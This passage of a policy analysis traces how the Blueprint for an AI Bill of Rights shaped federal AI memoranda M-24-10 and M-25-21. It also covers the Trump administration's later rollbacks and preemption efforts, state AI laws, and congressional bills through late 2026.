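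M-24-10 would not have covered Idaho's system, because a state agency ran it, even though it received federal funding. The system would probably have met the memo's definition of AI, despite being a simple spreadsheet. OMB excluded systems that only follow rules written by people, but Idaho had taken its formulas from a statistical model, and Friedler and Selbst read the definition as covering models as basic as linear regression. A federal agency running the same program would have had to examine the data, test the formulas, notify people of the cuts and, where practicable, offer them a human review. Biden's instruction to the Department of Health and Human Services was more relevant to Idaho's problem, but it called for a plan and did not itself make federal money conditional on safeguards.

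Even to sue a federal agency, the recipients would have needed a claim under the Constitution or another law. They won in Idaho because they already had an enforceable right to due process. Reaching a settlement took more than $40,000 in expert fees and over 2,000 hours of legal work, and by 2023 the two sides were back in court over the state's proposed replacement.

### How much the Blueprint contributed

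Much of what the government did after October 2022 resembles the Blueprint, but the Blueprint did not necessarily cause it. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the public records of 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence in its first year. Only five mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve did work in line with at least one of the principles, though that count may be off by one because the study names two exceptions rather than three.

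Some of this work continued earlier efforts or had another cause. Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021, for example, and Treasury appointed a responsible AI official under its plan to comply with Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had limited or no effect on the departments.

The study's method can show only which departments cited the Blueprint in public. It misses officials who used the Blueprint without mentioning it, and officials had little reason to cite a document that nobody had to follow. The study is even less useful for judging M-24-10, because OMB is not one of the 15 departments and issued the final memorandum after the year the study covers.

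Data & Society, a research institute, took a much more favorable view. Its *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) lists nine orders, bills and other documents as examples of the Blueprint's influence by that September. Some of the links are explicit. Connecticut set up a working group to assess the Blueprint and recommend state rules, and California's governor ordered agencies to write guidelines on generative AI that built on the Blueprint. Other links are doubtful, such as an April 2023 statement in which four federal agencies committed to enforcing existing law against biased automated systems. Lage and colleagues could not connect that statement to the Blueprint.

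A list of examples leaves out the governments that ignored the Blueprint and cannot show what the others would have done without it. Several of the nine items were also not binding, including an overview for state legislators and a California bill that was still a proposal.

The best evidence on whether the Blueprint influenced M-24-10 comes from Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint at OSTP and later contributed to the memorandum. She and Selbst conclude that the Blueprint "fed directly into" the memorandum. She was in a good position to know, though she has an interest in showing that her work mattered. The similarities between the two documents, especially on opting out and human review, support her conclusion. However, in the memorandum's section on minimum practices, Young mentioned the Blueprint only as one of several sources of additional good practice.

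The Blueprint probably had more influence on the memorandum's contents than on whether OMB wrote one. Congress had ordered OMB in 2020 to issue a policy on agencies' use of AI, including ways to identify and reduce discrimination, almost two years before OSTP published its five principles.

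## What the Trump administration removed and what it kept

In January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110. He then ordered a review of the policies that officials had made under it. The Blueprint's removal from the website had the least effect of these three changes.

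A new administration replaces the whole White House website, and the National Archives keeps the old one online. The Blueprint came down with the rest of Biden's site, including the economic advisers' pages and the Spanish-language pages, so its removal does not show that anyone singled it out. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy pages are still available in the Archives' copy, under a "frozen in time" banner. The Blueprint was not binding, so removing it changed no one's legal duties, but officials and companies looking up current federal policy became less likely to come across its five principles.

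Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, in clause 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended Biden's instructions to officials but did not cancel M-24-10, which OMB had issued separately and partly under acts of Congress.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". If a change would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum, M-24-18.

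The new administration could ignore the Blueprint. Trump did not name it in this order, and the review did not cover it, because OSTP had published it a year before Biden signed the order under review.

The ACLU's early article on the rollback did not mention the Blueprint. In it, ACLU lawyers Akselrod and Venzke wrote about the revoked order and about agencies removing AI guidelines and protections for jobseekers from their websites. For the rejected engineer, losing the hiring guidance probably mattered more than losing the Blueprint, although the law against sex discrimination remained. Akselrod and Venzke also warned that Trump was set to roll back Biden's protections completely. That prediction proved too pessimistic, at least for the government's own use of AI.

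### The replacement memorandum

OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, rescinded M-24-10 but kept much of its structure. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his first day, but the AI in Government Act required OMB to issue such a memorandum, and only Congress could remove that duty.

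Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a statement from the White House (2025) that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. Vought accordingly told agencies to remove barriers to AI and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept its risks. He also merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, and required minimum practices for it.

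The table compares the two memoranda by the Blueprint's principles, although Vought, unlike Young, never mentioned the Blueprint.

| Blueprint principle | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Testing, an impact assessment, independent review and monitoring, with a human review at least once a year | The same main steps, plus a signature from the person accepting the risk; periodic human review "where feasible", with no fixed interval |
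| Algorithmic discrimination | Look for proxies, compare performance across groups, reduce harmful disparities | Describe any data on protected classes, document effects on civil rights, describe any planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Data privacy | Document the data's source, quality and relevance | Document how the agency collected the data and whether it suits the task, and assess effects on privacy |
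| Notice and explanation | Public inventory, notice to people who interact with the system, notice to people it harms through an adverse decision | Public inventory; individual notice only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Human alternatives | Human review and opt-out, both where practicable | Human review and appeal "when appropriate"; opt-out only in pilot programs, when possible |

The same day, the ACLU welcomed that OMB had kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, along with the requirement to stop using AI that is not safe or fair enough. It objected that OMB had removed express notice of adverse decisions made by AI systems. Cody Venzke, its senior policy counsel, promised to monitor how agencies carried out the guidance and to push for stronger protections where OMB had weakened them.

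People are less likely to use the appeals that remain if they receive no notice, which is why OSTP had called notice a prerequisite for the other protections. Other laws may still require an agency to announce and explain a decision, as due process did in Idaho, but M-25-21 adds no such requirement.

The changes went further than the ACLU's short statement, which did not mention that the general right to opt out had been removed or that agencies no longer had an express duty to look for proxies and compare results across demographic groups. An agency could still choose to run those checks, and it would need something like them to find unlawful discrimination. An agency that tests only overall accuracy might never notice that its hiring software marks down résumés containing the word "women's". If the engineer applied for a federal job under M-25-21, the agency would still have to test the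 software and, when appropriate, offer her an appeal, but it would not have to tell her that AI had ranked her.

Vought also weakened public consultation by no longer requiring agencies to consult the communities a system affects, including underserved ones, as Young had. Agencies only had to give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

### Which systems the rules cover

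Both memoranda contain a list of uses that agencies must presume are covered. Vought's list is shorter. It omits several uses that Young had included:

- detecting cheating by students and influencing school admissions
- screening tenants and valuing homes
- assessing whether a parent should keep custody of a child
- detecting emotions or deception

These uses can still count as high-impact, because the general definition includes significant effects on civil rights and on access to education, housing and credit, but an agency now has to decide that itself. Omitting child protection, one of Moore's concerns in 2022, probably matters little, because neither memorandum covered the state and local agencies that make most child protection decisions.

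Agencies could also remove a listed system from the category more easily. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. In 2025 another agency official could make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB could ask to see the determination. Agencies still had to publish a summary. *Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the newer approach as more flexible and agency-driven.

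Vought left the test for waivers unchanged, including the undefined term "unacceptable impediment" that had worried the ACLU. He added an exemption for pilot programs of "limited scale and duration", without defining either limit. The chief AI officer has to approve each pilot, and the agency should apply the minimum practices where practicable. Young had encouraged pilots as a stage of testing, but with safeguards. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since an agency cannot learn everything about a system in a laboratory, but a pilot that helps decide actual benefit claims can harm the claimants.

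The exceptions for security agencies barely changed. Intelligence agencies still do not have to follow the minimum practices, and the memorandum still excludes national security systems. Federal police remain covered, and the list of presumed high-impact uses still includes facial recognition, crime forecasting and tracking vehicles in public. M-24-10 had also required agencies to publish yearly totals for the AI uses they left out of their public inventories, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they followed the minimum practices. M-25-21 does not require this, so the public learns less about the uses agencies leave out.

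Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices or stop using the system. The deadline in M-24-10 had been December 2024, so the replacement gave them another 16 months. Outsiders can look for evidence of compliance in the agencies' inventories, compliance plans and waiver summaries, but these documents cannot show whether a test was any good or an appeal was fair. Vought, like Young, stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public.

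### The administration's campaign against state laws

Neither memorandum governs how private companies use AI. With no federal statute on the subject, states had begun to write their own rules, and from 2025 the administration tried to stop or limit those rules. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption.

The ACLU objected before the administration issued an order on the subject. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. The ACLU said the plan would cut off AI-related federal funding to states with strong protections and direct the Federal Communications Commission to review their laws. It argued that Trump was acting without statutory authority and against the will of Congress, since the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove preemption from a major bill. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed preemption.

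The vote was strong evidence of what senators wanted, but declining to preempt state laws is different from forbidding the executive branch to challenge them. The ACLU's point about authority is stronger, because an action plan cannot cancel a state law. The threat to funding was more serious. In 2023 the ACLU had asked the government to use federal money to spread AI safeguards to state programs, and two years later the administration proposed using the same kind of pressure to discourage them.

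The ACLU also opposed the plan's changes to the voluntary federal AI risk management framework. The administration wanted to remove references to misinformation, climate, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The ACLU feared that developers would then pay less attention to discrimination.

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The ACLU's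 argument from July applies equally to this order. Within days, EPIC's Alan Butler similarly wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

Trump argued in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that American leadership in AI would promote national and economic security, and that Biden had tried to "paralyze this industry". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A sensible argument for a single standard is that a company selling the same software across the country could otherwise face dozens of different rules, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. A national statute could also help individuals, because their rights would no longer depend on where they live.

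Whether it would help them depends on what the statute requires. EPIC said the March framework offered little protection. If Congress displaced state laws and imposed few duties of its own, people in the more protective states would lose rights and people elsewhere would gain little.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. A policy statement would not settle the matter in any case, because courts decide whether federal law preempts state law.

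By then, Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act, which faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. It relies mainly on notice, and EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced the legislature, though it had amended the act before. OMB, by contrast, had kept testing and dropped individual notice. Someone challenging a decision would want both notice and testing, since a test result can help her show what was wrong with the software.

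Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Waivers in the Clarity Act

In September 2026 the ACLU opposed Section 509 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill. The section would let companies seek waivers from existing federal financial regulations for "AI test projects". On the morning of a procedural vote, the ACLU (2026) urged senators to block the provision. It also joined other rights groups in a letter to Congress.

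According to the ACLU, the waivers could cover any regulation from a financial regulator, including those on privacy, security, consumer protection and civil rights. A company testing software that makes lending decisions could then reject applicants without telling them why or considering whether the software discriminates. Jina John, the ACLU's senior policy counsel on AI, said companies already had plenty of freedom to do basic research and should not use the public as "guinea pigs".

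The provision matters more than its place in a cryptocurrency bill might suggest, because existing law already gives many rejected borrowers a right to know why they were rejected. The ACLU's phrase "free pass" may be too strong, since a company would first have to seek a waiver, and a waiver from a regulation might leave duties in the underlying statute intact. But regulators' detailed rules often determine what a lender has to do in practice, and an applicant might not know that her lender had a waiver.

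The ACLU was also asking for new limits on police surveillance. That month it sent Chad Marlow, another senior policy counsel, to a Senate hearing on automatic license plate readers, which it wanted banned. It also filed a brief in a Nevada federal court supporting Jason Killinger, whom police had wrongly arrested based on an incorrect facial recognition result. These efforts were closer to its January 2022 proposals than to Moore's milder statement that October.

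### Where Congress stood at the end of 2026

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But at the end of November, the administration's main attempts at preemption were still an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast noted that none of them was a statute.

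The leading bill on preemption was the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June the two had circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill is narrower than Trump's order. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, set conditions on what they buy, and regulate the businesses that use AI.

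This last exception would matter to the rejected engineer, because a state could still require employers to tell applicants about hiring software or offer them a human review. The effect is less clear for an employer that builds its own software, as Amazon did, because it is both a developer and a user. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the exceptions would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

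On 19 November Trahan proposed going further, with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that were less protective. This would answer much of the objection to a national standard, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A Democratic majority was due to take control of the House in January 2027, which improved the prospects for such a version. It would still have to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.
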